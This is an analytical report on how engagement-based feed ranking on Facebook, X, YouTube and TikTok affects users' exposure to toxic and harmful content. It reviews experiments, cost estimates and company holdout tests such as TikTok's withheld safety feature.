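Unlike the earlier experiment, this one included a control group for which the extension hid a matching proportion of posts at random. That had no effect on mental health, so the removal of toxic posts in particular seems to have mattered, rather than the disruption of the feed.

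The researchers' explanation is that toxic posts often carry news about people the user knows or identifies with. For example, an aunt's unpleasant rant about the council also tells her niece what the family is arguing about. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. It was 0.17 standard deviations among people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 among those who mainly used X, and only 0.01 among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable side came from the user's own side.

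The result is surprising enough to need replication. According to the researchers, the damage is about half as large as the benefit distressed women got from a therapy app, which seems like a lot for a filter that works only on a desktop browser. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger sample, although their rankings changed feeds in other ways. The 2022 experiment also found no effect, but only about half of its participants answered the final survey.

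If the finding holds up, platforms can't count on users being grateful for cleaner feeds. The finding doesn't show that hiding hate is a mistake, because the questionnaires covered only the people who would have read the posts, not the people the posts attacked. A company also can't predict from someone's worse mental health whether they will use its app more or less, since lonely people may do either.

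### From lost minutes to lost profit

The models use an invented value for the harm penalty at which a platform would rather not show a toxic post, and the experiments can supply a rough estimate. On Facebook, the 2022 experiment reduced the advertisements each user saw by 2.3 a day. At that year's American price of $6.72 per thousand, Facebook lost about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 over a year. The extension hid about 3.5 items per user per day (4.9% of 71), so each hidden item cost Facebook roughly 0.4 cents. A penalty of half a cent per view would have made hiding them worthwhile.

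On Twitter, where advertisements were cheaper and their number fell less, the same calculation gives less than a hundredth of a cent per hidden item. Kalra's figure of one rupee for 2.5 toxic posts is 0.4 rupees each, or roughly half a US cent. That is close to the Facebook figure even though Indian advertising generally earns far less per view, which is another sign that abandoning personalisation is an expensive way to reduce hate.

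These are short-run losses of advertising revenue, before the company or its customers respond. Advertisers might pay more to appear in a cleaner feed, but Facebook's price per advertisement would have to rise by more than a third to make up for showing 27% fewer. No experiment has tested whether it would rise that much, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues are doubtful. They note that Twitter's price per thousand ad impressions fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover alarmed advertisers, but had reached $2.23 by 2024.

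Facebook could also show more advertisements in the time users still spend there. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the advertisements that some of their 1,810 participants would have seen on Facebook, and time on the platform rose by only 6%. If users care so little about advertisements, showing a few more should drive very few of them away. But the extra advertisements might sell for less, and if adding them raised profits, Facebook would presumably have done it already.

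The toxicity-hiding experiment lasted six weeks, which is long enough to measure changes in users' habits but not whether they stay on the platform in the long term. The loss of engagement stayed about the same from week to week. At the end, 91% of the treated group was still active, against 87.5% of the control group, but this difference could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it lasted six months, and treated users were still spending less time on Facebook. Neither experiment could detect a small change in the number of people who quit each year, and such a change could outweigh all the effects measured here.

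When the 2022 extension hid a post, the next one moved up. The extension couldn't request a better replacement from Facebook, and in a short comment section there might be nothing left to read. A platform could choose the most engaging harmless post from thousands of candidates for each free slot. It could also demote toxic posts a little instead of removing them, and train its ranking model on how people respond. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did none of this during the experiment because their systems didn't detect the hiding, and they kept offering the treated group material as toxic as the control group's. This suggests that a company making the change itself would lose less.

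The study's design may also have made the loss look too small. The extension worked only on desktop browsers, where participants said they spent about 60% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time, so they could still find toxic posts on their phones. At least on Twitter, they didn't switch to their phones in response, since they posted less from mobile devices too. A company that filtered every device would remove more toxicity and might lose more engagement.

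These experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so they can't show whether what creators would make under a new ranking would hold attention as well as what they make now.

Treated users spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube combined, and 1.8 more across 38 other sites. Both totals are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the lost time went to competitors such as Reddit. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had seen the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms. A company that reduces harmful content when its rivals don't therefore loses some business to them, and some of the users' exposure to harmful content moves to the rivals' sites.

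A rule that covered all large platforms would leave users with fewer unfiltered alternatives, so each company would probably lose less than if it acted alone. Users could still turn to small sites or private messages, though time spent on messaging services didn't rise in the toxicity-hiding experiment.

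## Whether engagement ranking increases harmful exposure

Hiding toxic posts shows what those posts are worth to a platform, but not how they got into the feed. If Ana follows three people who post videos of fights, she will see fights however her feed is ranked. To find out how much harmful exposure engagement ranking adds, researchers compare the feed it produces with a baseline feed for the same person, usually a chronological one.

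Most comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds come from X, because its users could open both. The ranked feed on X has generally contained angrier and more toxic posts. The main experiment on Facebook and Instagram had mixed results. On YouTube, many people seem to reach extreme videos without following a recommendation.

### Angrier tweets in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all these tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

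The clearest difference was in anger. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and for political tweets the difference was 0.75. According to a 2023 version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

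The tweets chosen by the algorithm also made people feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. The participants rated the tweets, and partisans may see hostility where others see a fair point, but the language model GPT-4 produced similar results when it rated the text of the same tweets. Milli and colleagues also registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick out the most striking of their 26 outcomes afterwards.

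The researchers then asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Across all tweets, people preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, although Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence against the claim that engagement ranking gives people the political content they want, but the failure is modest, since overall they liked the ranked feed no less than the chronological one.

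### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed.

The improvement may have a drawback. Tweets from the other political side made up 16% of political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. The stated-preference feed became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other side. It became less hostile mainly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants seem to have wanted less abuse specifically of people like themselves.

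People's stated preferences don't always favor their own group. Milli and colleagues cite research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where engagement ranking increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Political loyalty may be more deliberate than a preference for one's own race or religion, in which case asking people to reflect wouldn't weaken it.

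A small change in how the ranking handled ties avoided much of the problem. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, rather than at random, hostile content fell sharply and people didn't see more tweets from their own side.

The third feed could only reuse tweets from the first two, which had 2.35 tweets in common on average. The researchers were therefore choosing ten tweets from about 18, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

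### What users value and what they reply to

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether X promotes posts that match its users' values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in each post in their feeds.

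Epstein and colleagues used a stricter baseline than a plain comparison of two feeds. They took only posts from accounts each person followed and measured which ones the algorithm promoted into the For You feed, so posts from accounts they didn't follow couldn't affect the result.

To measure the fit, the researchers compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with a ranking of the same values based on the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and held back posts about caring and dependability.

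| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things they agreed with, and only replies showed a different pattern. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a press release about the study, therefore overgeneralizes in stating that users engage more with content they disagree with. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X counts the replies as interest, and the feed shows them more posts of that kind.

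The evidence for that loop is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65 replies. A simpler explanation might account for much of the party difference. If X promoted tradition and security to everybody, the feed would suit Republicans better even if Democrats never replied to posts. A second study by the same team again found a poorer fit for Democrats (a correlation of −0.20), but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

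404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the system's reply predictions contributed most to people seeing ragebait, or posts meant to provoke anger. Bier said, without giving data, that a "15x boost" for predicted replies to friends' posts had since reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In X's published weights, such replies count for 20 instead of 5, which is 15 points more, not 15 times as much.

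A post can fit poorly with someone's values without being harmful, as a post praising tradition might. A poor fit also doesn't always mean that a feed is working against its users. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when participants built feeds around their chosen values, the order of the posts was uncorrelated with X's engagement ranking. This would suggest that the ranking disregards people's values more than it works against them.

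### Toxic posts in November 2024

Morosini and colleagues measured exposure to harmful content more directly. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, just after polls opened in the US presidential election, to November 28. GPT-4o controlled each account, following a fixed description of an American's age, background and political outlook. Each account spent four sessions a day on the For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed.

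Toxic posts were 39% more common in the For You feed, with a plausible range of 14% to 70%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning accounts, but right-leaning accounts showed no clear effect. This difference resembles the party gap that Epstein and colleagues found two months earlier.

The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read its replies or ignore it, but they never wrote anything. This also complicates the study's explanation, because the accounts' own angry replies can't have produced the toxic feed. X may have predicted that the accounts would reply because similar users did, or it may have treated reading the replies as a sign of interest.

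Two features of the design may have exaggerated the difference. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, which may be tamer than the mixture of accounts a person collects over ten years. Each account also had to do something active at least once every five posts, far more often than most people do. On the other hand, each account used both feeds, so activity in one could have influenced the other and made the feeds more alike.

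### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had used the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

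| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each figure in the first column, for switching on, is unlikely to be due to chance, but every figure in the second, for switching off, could be. Too small a sample doesn't explain the difference, because 3,759 people were in the test of switching off and only 1,206 in the test of switching on. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

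A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both the chronological and ranked feeds for several hundred participants. The ranking algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%. It reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. The average post in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

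Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had so little effect because people keep following the accounts they found through it. Participants who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, the chronological feeds available to them contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more likely to have been to college. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

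The finding matters for studies of harm because it affects the baseline, although political leaning is not a measure of harm and none of this shows that X exposed anyone to harmful material. If the algorithm influences whom people follow, it also shapes the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds may understate its full effect. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) cites an estimate that X's "Who to follow" suggestions produce more than an eighth of all follows.

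In newer studies, researchers can also no longer assume that a feed limited to followed accounts is chronological. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X now ranks the Following feed too.

### Rebuilding X's ranking

X's For You feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, but unlike a chronological feed it also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, filters some material, and in 2023 boosted paying subscribers. Comparing the two feeds measures the combined effect of all these differences, so some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the scoring formula by rebuilding it.

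Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed X's 2023 system and ran it on simulated users, calibrated with tweets from the 2024 election. They classed tweets as low-credibility if they linked to unreliable websites. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement with low-credibility tweets and 46% with high-credibility ones. Low-credibility tweets got more of their engagement from quick reactions such as likes and retweets.

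Because X adds its predictions together, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. When Li and Gao changed the weights, the advantage of low-credibility tweets barely shrank and sometimes grew. It fell significantly only when they required a minimum level of predicted replies and quotations before a tweet could get its full score.

Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, while Epstein and colleagues describe them as often a sign of a quarrel. Both could be right about different posts. A rule that required predicted replies might hold back an unreliable story that people share without reading, but do nothing about an insult that thousands of people answer. The simulation can't show how large either effect would be on X, because its users do only what the researchers programmed them to do.

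Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed a different part of X's system, which suggests accounts to follow. They collected 2.5 million suggestions shown to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024, and inferred from them where X's model placed each account in its internal space. Positions along one direction in that space had a correlation of 0.89 with accounts' left-right political positions. The study didn't measure harmful posts, but it shows how a system could come to treat left-wing and right-wing users differently without being given explicit information about politics.

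Any reconstruction of X's ranking system from its public code involves guesswork. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced posts backwards from the finished feed through roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had published by 2025. At 13 points they could trace no further because the code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The public code also contained unused remnants of the 2023 system, so a reader could easily analyse a rule that had no effect. X published more of its filters and weights in August 2026, which the audit did not cover.

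### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

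People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's ranking therefore reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources but increased exposure to incivility and slurs.

In a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and four colleagues disputed the result on untrustworthy sources. They showed that emergency changes to Facebook's feed had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that served as the experiment's control. Meta made 63 of these "break glass" changes from about the start of November 2020, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Meta intended them to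 limit false claims of voter fraud.

Temporary changes like these could reverse the result of comparing ranked and chronological feeds. Suppose that 4% of the posts in Ana's ranked feed normally come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 3% in a chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed would cut her exposure by a quarter. If emergency measures lowered the ranked figure to 2%, the same switch would raise her exposure by half. These numbers are invented, and neither the letter nor the experiment establishes which of Facebook's feeds would have contained a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources in a normal month.

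The finding on incivility is more reliable because the emergency measures targeted false claims about the vote rather than insults. If they also removed some uncivil posts from the ranked feed, the experiment would have understated how much incivility the normal ranking adds.

The two sides disagree about who knew about the measures. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been open about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* points out that the original study did not account for them.

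A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but showed people less from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. This reduced both uncivil content and content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, whereas chronological order had reduced one and increased the other. A company can therefore reduce both without abandoning ranking, although people in this experiment also saw less from sources they probably liked.

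### Extreme videos on YouTube

Critics of YouTube often argued that its recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step towards political extremism. Li and Gao cite a 2020 audit that traced such paths through the channels YouTube recommended. The existence of a path doesn't show how many people take it, and later research raised doubts about the critics' argument. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. Gauthier and colleagues report that research on YouTube has found little evidence that its algorithm traps people in filter bubbles.

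These studies are good evidence that recommendations don't usually turn people with no interest in extremism into regular viewers of it. If 100 people watch an extreme video and 80 of them arrive from a subscription or an outside link, changing the recommendations would directly affect at most the other 20.

The count may still understate the recommender's influence. Some of the 80 might have subscribed because YouTube once recommended the channel, and Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of effect on X. To measure the separate effect of subscriptions, researchers would need to know how each one began. The count may also overstate the recommender's influence, since some of the 20 might have searched for the video if YouTube had not recommended it.

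Other audits have found that recommendations lean towards worse material. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) examined the titles, descriptions and transcripts of recommended videos and reported that, among the more toxic ones, toxicity increased. It concludes that YouTube promotes such videos to maximise engagement, but a rise in toxicity doesn't establish its cause. The study of far-right content that Kovacs and colleagues cite had a similar finding. Recommendations could lean this way even if most viewing of extreme videos still came from subscribers, because what the system recommends and who watches extreme videos are separate questions.

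### Why the results differ

Each of the feed comparisons tested one version of one company's algorithm, and they defined problematic content in different ways.

| Study | Platform and date | Baseline | Ranked feed compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | Fewer untrustworthy sources, with emergency measures in force for part of the time; more incivility on Facebook |
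| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Latest tweets from followed accounts | More anger and hostility |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, July–September 2023 | Chronological feed | More conservative posts and activists, less news; harm not measured |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, September–October 2024 | Posts from followed accounts | Worse fit with users' values, especially for Democrats |
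| Morosini and colleagues | X, November 2024 | Chronological feed | More toxic posts, mainly for left-leaning accounts |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different types of harm. Ranked feeds had more incivility on Facebook, more hostility on Twitter and more toxicity on X than chronological feeds did. The main result in the opposite direction concerns untrustworthy sources, which neither Milli and colleagues nor Morosini and colleagues measured.

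Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one could plausibly affect incivility and misinformation differently, because a platform's ranking combines predicted engagement with deliberate demotion, and a chronological feed removes both. Suppose an insult and a false health story each have an engagement score 50% above average, and the platform cuts the score of false stories by 70%. The insult ends up at 1.5 times the average and the false story at 0.45 times. The ranked feed would then contain more insults than a chronological feed, but fewer false stories. A platform that demoted insults but not false stories would produce the reverse.

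If that is right, engagement ranking on its own probably has a worse effect than the Facebook result suggests, because the demotions hid some of it. The effect of the whole system depends on how strongly a company counteracts its own engagement predictions, which the company can change within days, as Meta did in November 2020.

Elon Musk bought Twitter before any of the X studies in the table were done, so some of their findings might also reflect his preferences rather than the pursuit of engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research in which Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. So engagement ranking, or something else about the platform, was probably producing at least part of the political tilt.

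None of the comparisons in the table covers self-harm, eating disorders or similar material. Much of the concern about such material involves TikTok, where researchers have mostly compared automated accounts that behave differently. This method can reveal a feedback loop, but not what the accounts would have been shown under a different ranking. Findings about angry political posts on X are weak evidence of how engagement ranking affects a depressed teenager's video feed.

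### More exposure without a change of mind

In the 2020 experiments, three months of chronological feeds made a large difference to the content people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that the researchers had expected chronological ranking to reduce polarisation. People often cite the lack of effect on attitudes as proof that algorithms do little damage, but someone who reads more slurs has had more harmful exposure even if they don't vote differently.

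The 2020 result and the X experiment also agree more than they first appear to. Guess and colleagues switched off the ranked feed for people who were already using one and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues did the same with 3,759 people and also found no effect. They found an effect only among people who switched the algorithm on, which the Meta study didn't test.

When attitudes did change, the result depended on what researchers asked and when. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other side right after each tweet, so their result may reflect irritation that soon passed. Gauthier and colleagues asked after seven weeks and found changed opinions on current events but no change in dislike of the other party. Yet AAAS's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings towards the other party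 within days by reordering hostile posts on X. That reordering targeted only hostile posts, whereas switching feeds also changes how much news, entertainment and other content people see.

A better test of long-term effects would assign people to a ranked or chronological feed on the day they join a platform, before its algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Researchers would struggle to run this test without the platform's cooperation, because they can usually recruit only people who already have accounts.

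## What companies' own tests and documents show

Outside researchers have to recruit volunteers, and most can change only what a browser displays. A company can change the ranking itself for millions of randomly chosen people, on every device, and record their viewing time, return visits and the resulting revenue. Its staff can therefore measure the losses from a safety change far more precisely than the browser experiments did. Companies rarely publish these results, so most of what the public knows comes from leaks, lawsuits and company blog posts.

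### How a holdout test works

Companies usually try a new feature on a small group before giving it to everyone. In a holdout test, the company instead gives the change to most users and withholds it from a random group. Because the group is random, a clear difference between it and the other users must come from the change. Some companies keep a holdout running for months to catch slow effects, such as people gradually giving up the app.

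The size of the holdout determines how small an effect the company can detect. If σ is the standard deviation of daily use, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, the standard error of the difference in average use is:

SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose Ana's app has 150 million users who spend an average of 90 minutes a day on it, with a standard deviation of 90 minutes.

| Share held out | People without the change | Margin of error (two standard errors) |
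|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 28 seconds a day (0.5%) |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 9 seconds a day (0.16%) |
| 10% | 15 million | 3 seconds a day (0.05%) |

A company needs far fewer than 15 million people to check whether a safeguard works. Suppose one user in a thousand has a feed dominated by sad videos, and the safeguard halves that number. The company would expect about 150 such feeds in a holdout of 150,000 people without the safeguard, and about 75 in a group of the same size with it. A gap that wide would almost never occur by chance. A holdout of 15 million is useful mainly for detecting tiny changes in use or extremely rare harms, although a company might also choose 10% out of habit.

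The company must then decide how much lost use to accept, which implicitly puts a price on harm. Suppose a change spares each user four harmful views a month but reduces viewing by two minutes, worth 0.4 cents. The company pays 0.1 cents for each harmful view it prevents. If it keeps the change, its harm penalty (the value it places on avoiding one harmful view) is probably at least 0.1 cents, and if it drops the change because of the cost, the penalty is lower. A list of accepted and refused changes, with their measured costs, would let modellers estimate bounds on the penalty, which they otherwise have to invent.

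### TikTok's 10%

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could do harm through repetition. It did not mention that about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, would not get this protection. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this on August 4, 2026, using a confidential review that TikTok's staff wrote in March 2023. The company had handed over the review in litigation, and a court had sealed it.

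The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok tested for up to a year whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the review's explanation that the decision about how users would be affected was "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people using the app each day, along with other key figures.

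That sentence is good evidence that TikTok left more people unprotected than it otherwise would have, to measure use. It doesn't show that TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if use had fallen. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* points out that a company unsure about a feature would normally start with a small group. Giving the safeguard to 90% of users suggests that TikTok already expected to keep it. But a company that spends a year tracking how much a safeguard reduces use presumably wants the option of acting on the result.

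The safeguard's measured effects on use of TikTok and on how often feeds repeated harmful themes are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it worked or how much it reduced use.

### The review of one account

TikTok's staff wrote the review after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety on the app and about the TikTok account of a 16-year-old from New York State, who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly assigned his account to the control group on January 25 of that year.

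The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. Almost 10% broke the company's rules, and 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggle, which the rules allowed. Together, the two groups made up about five in every six videos if they don't overlap, as The Next Web's account implies. The reviewers wrote that the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

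These figures describe what he saw, but they can't establish why he died or what his feed would have contained with the safeguard switched on. Pixel Envy concedes that users with the newer system probably saw depressing videos too. TikTok could have compared how often such feeds occurred in the control group and among everyone else, which would be much stronger evidence about the safeguard than any single account. By one outside estimate, he watched about six times as many videos as the median user, so his feed was not typical. Still, a safeguard against repetition matters most for people who watch that much.

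The reviewers recommended holding out less than 1% of users, for seven days. Cutting a one-year test of 10% to a one-week test of 1% would reduce the total time people spent without protection by a factor of about 500. (They put 1% of American users at 1.8 million or more, which doesn't match 15 million for 10%. TikTok may have grown in the meantime, or the two figures may count users differently.)

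A one-week test, however, could overstate how much viewing a safeguard loses. In the earlier example of Ana's app, a harmless feed took about six weeks to overtake a harmful one in total viewing. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who told Bloomberg he hadn't known about the company's test, thought the control group was too large and that TikTok should have left out minors and content such as suicide videos. Those changes would allow a company to run a longer test on adults and less dangerous material.

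TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. In a statement to Businessweek, the company said it was "deeply committed" to keeping people safe, especially teenagers, and that it invested heavily in detecting and removing videos that break its rules. That investment doesn't address the 73% of videos that broke no rules.

There is a reasonable case for control groups, since nobody had the safeguard before 2021 and TikTok couldn't have known whether it helped without a comparison. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who called the decision "depraved", accepted that companies commonly test whether features work. In their letter of August 19, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), they objected to the inclusion of children and to the apparent interest in engagement, which they described as "trying to put the price tag on safety".

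They asked 13 questions and set a deadline of September 1. Several would fill the main gaps in the evidence:

- What metrics did TikTok use to judge the experiment, including watch time, retention and advertising revenue?
- What were the complete results, including any difference in harmful exposure between the groups?
- Has TikTok ever dropped or weakened a safety feature because of its effect on engagement?
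- Which other American experiments since 2019 have withheld a protection from some users?
- Does TikTok still run such experiments on minors?

The senators also requested the full review. By September 5, Businessweek was making the document public, according to Cretalive's *Αυτό είναι το απόρρητο έγγραφο που το TikTok δεν ήθελε να δουν* (2026).

### A button that did nothing

TikTok's "Algo Refresh" tool is for people who want to reset their recommendations. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok gave thousands of people who turned it on a version that did nothing. A judge unsealed the allegations on October 7, 2026. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that these people included teenagers and children, and that TikTok ran the tests repeatedly in 2023 to study time on the site and advertising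 revenue.

The alleged design makes statistical sense. People who ask for a reset differ from people who don't, perhaps because they are unhappier with their feeds, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. If everyone in the test has asked for a reset and only half get one, any difference between the two halves comes from the reset. But the method depends on deceiving people who had asked for help, whereas the 2021 control group hadn't asked for anything. A TikTok product manager allegedly made a similar objection in an internal chat, writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

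New York also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it would reset the algorithm. European Commission officials have made a similar complaint about refreshing the feed.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that it ran tests in which some traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. Whether that is right depends on the comparison. Those users were no worse off than before, but if the safeguard being tested worked, they were worse off than everyone else. TikTok's 2025 risk report to the EU somewhat weakens the denial, because the company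 lowered its rating for a category that includes repeated harmful themes after taking its safeguards into account, and if those safeguards reduce risk, users without them face more of it.

No court has ruled on the allegations. New York took its account of the 2021 test from Bloomberg's reporting, so the lawsuit doesn't independently confirm it. The state cites TikTok's internal messages for its claims about Algo Refresh.

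### Facebook's points for comments

The fullest record of how a company weighed engagement against harm comes from Facebook. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives, over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The Wall Street Journal described the formula in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people involved were. The documents also gave a commercial reason for the change. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

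Facebook's researchers soon reported side effects, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards attacks because these now spread further. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new algorithm.

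These findings are suggestive, but they aren't a controlled test of the 2018 change. Reshares might have contained more toxic material under the old weights too, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has an obvious motive to blame Facebook. Still, the party's account fits the evidence that people post more outrage when it gets them likes and shares.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. That may well be true, but the change could still have made the feed angrier.

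### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook's staff proposed and tested many remedies. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Washington Post revealed several of them in 2020 and 2021.

Facebook's ranking gave extra credit to posts it expected to travel through long chains of reshares. Staff found that removing this credit for political and health posts reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook removed the credit for those posts in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an employee's summary of the meeting, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the score for meaningful social interactions.

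Facebook asked users in a survey whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. People then saw less harmful content, but they opened Facebook less often. The company chose a weaker demotion that did not reduce visits.

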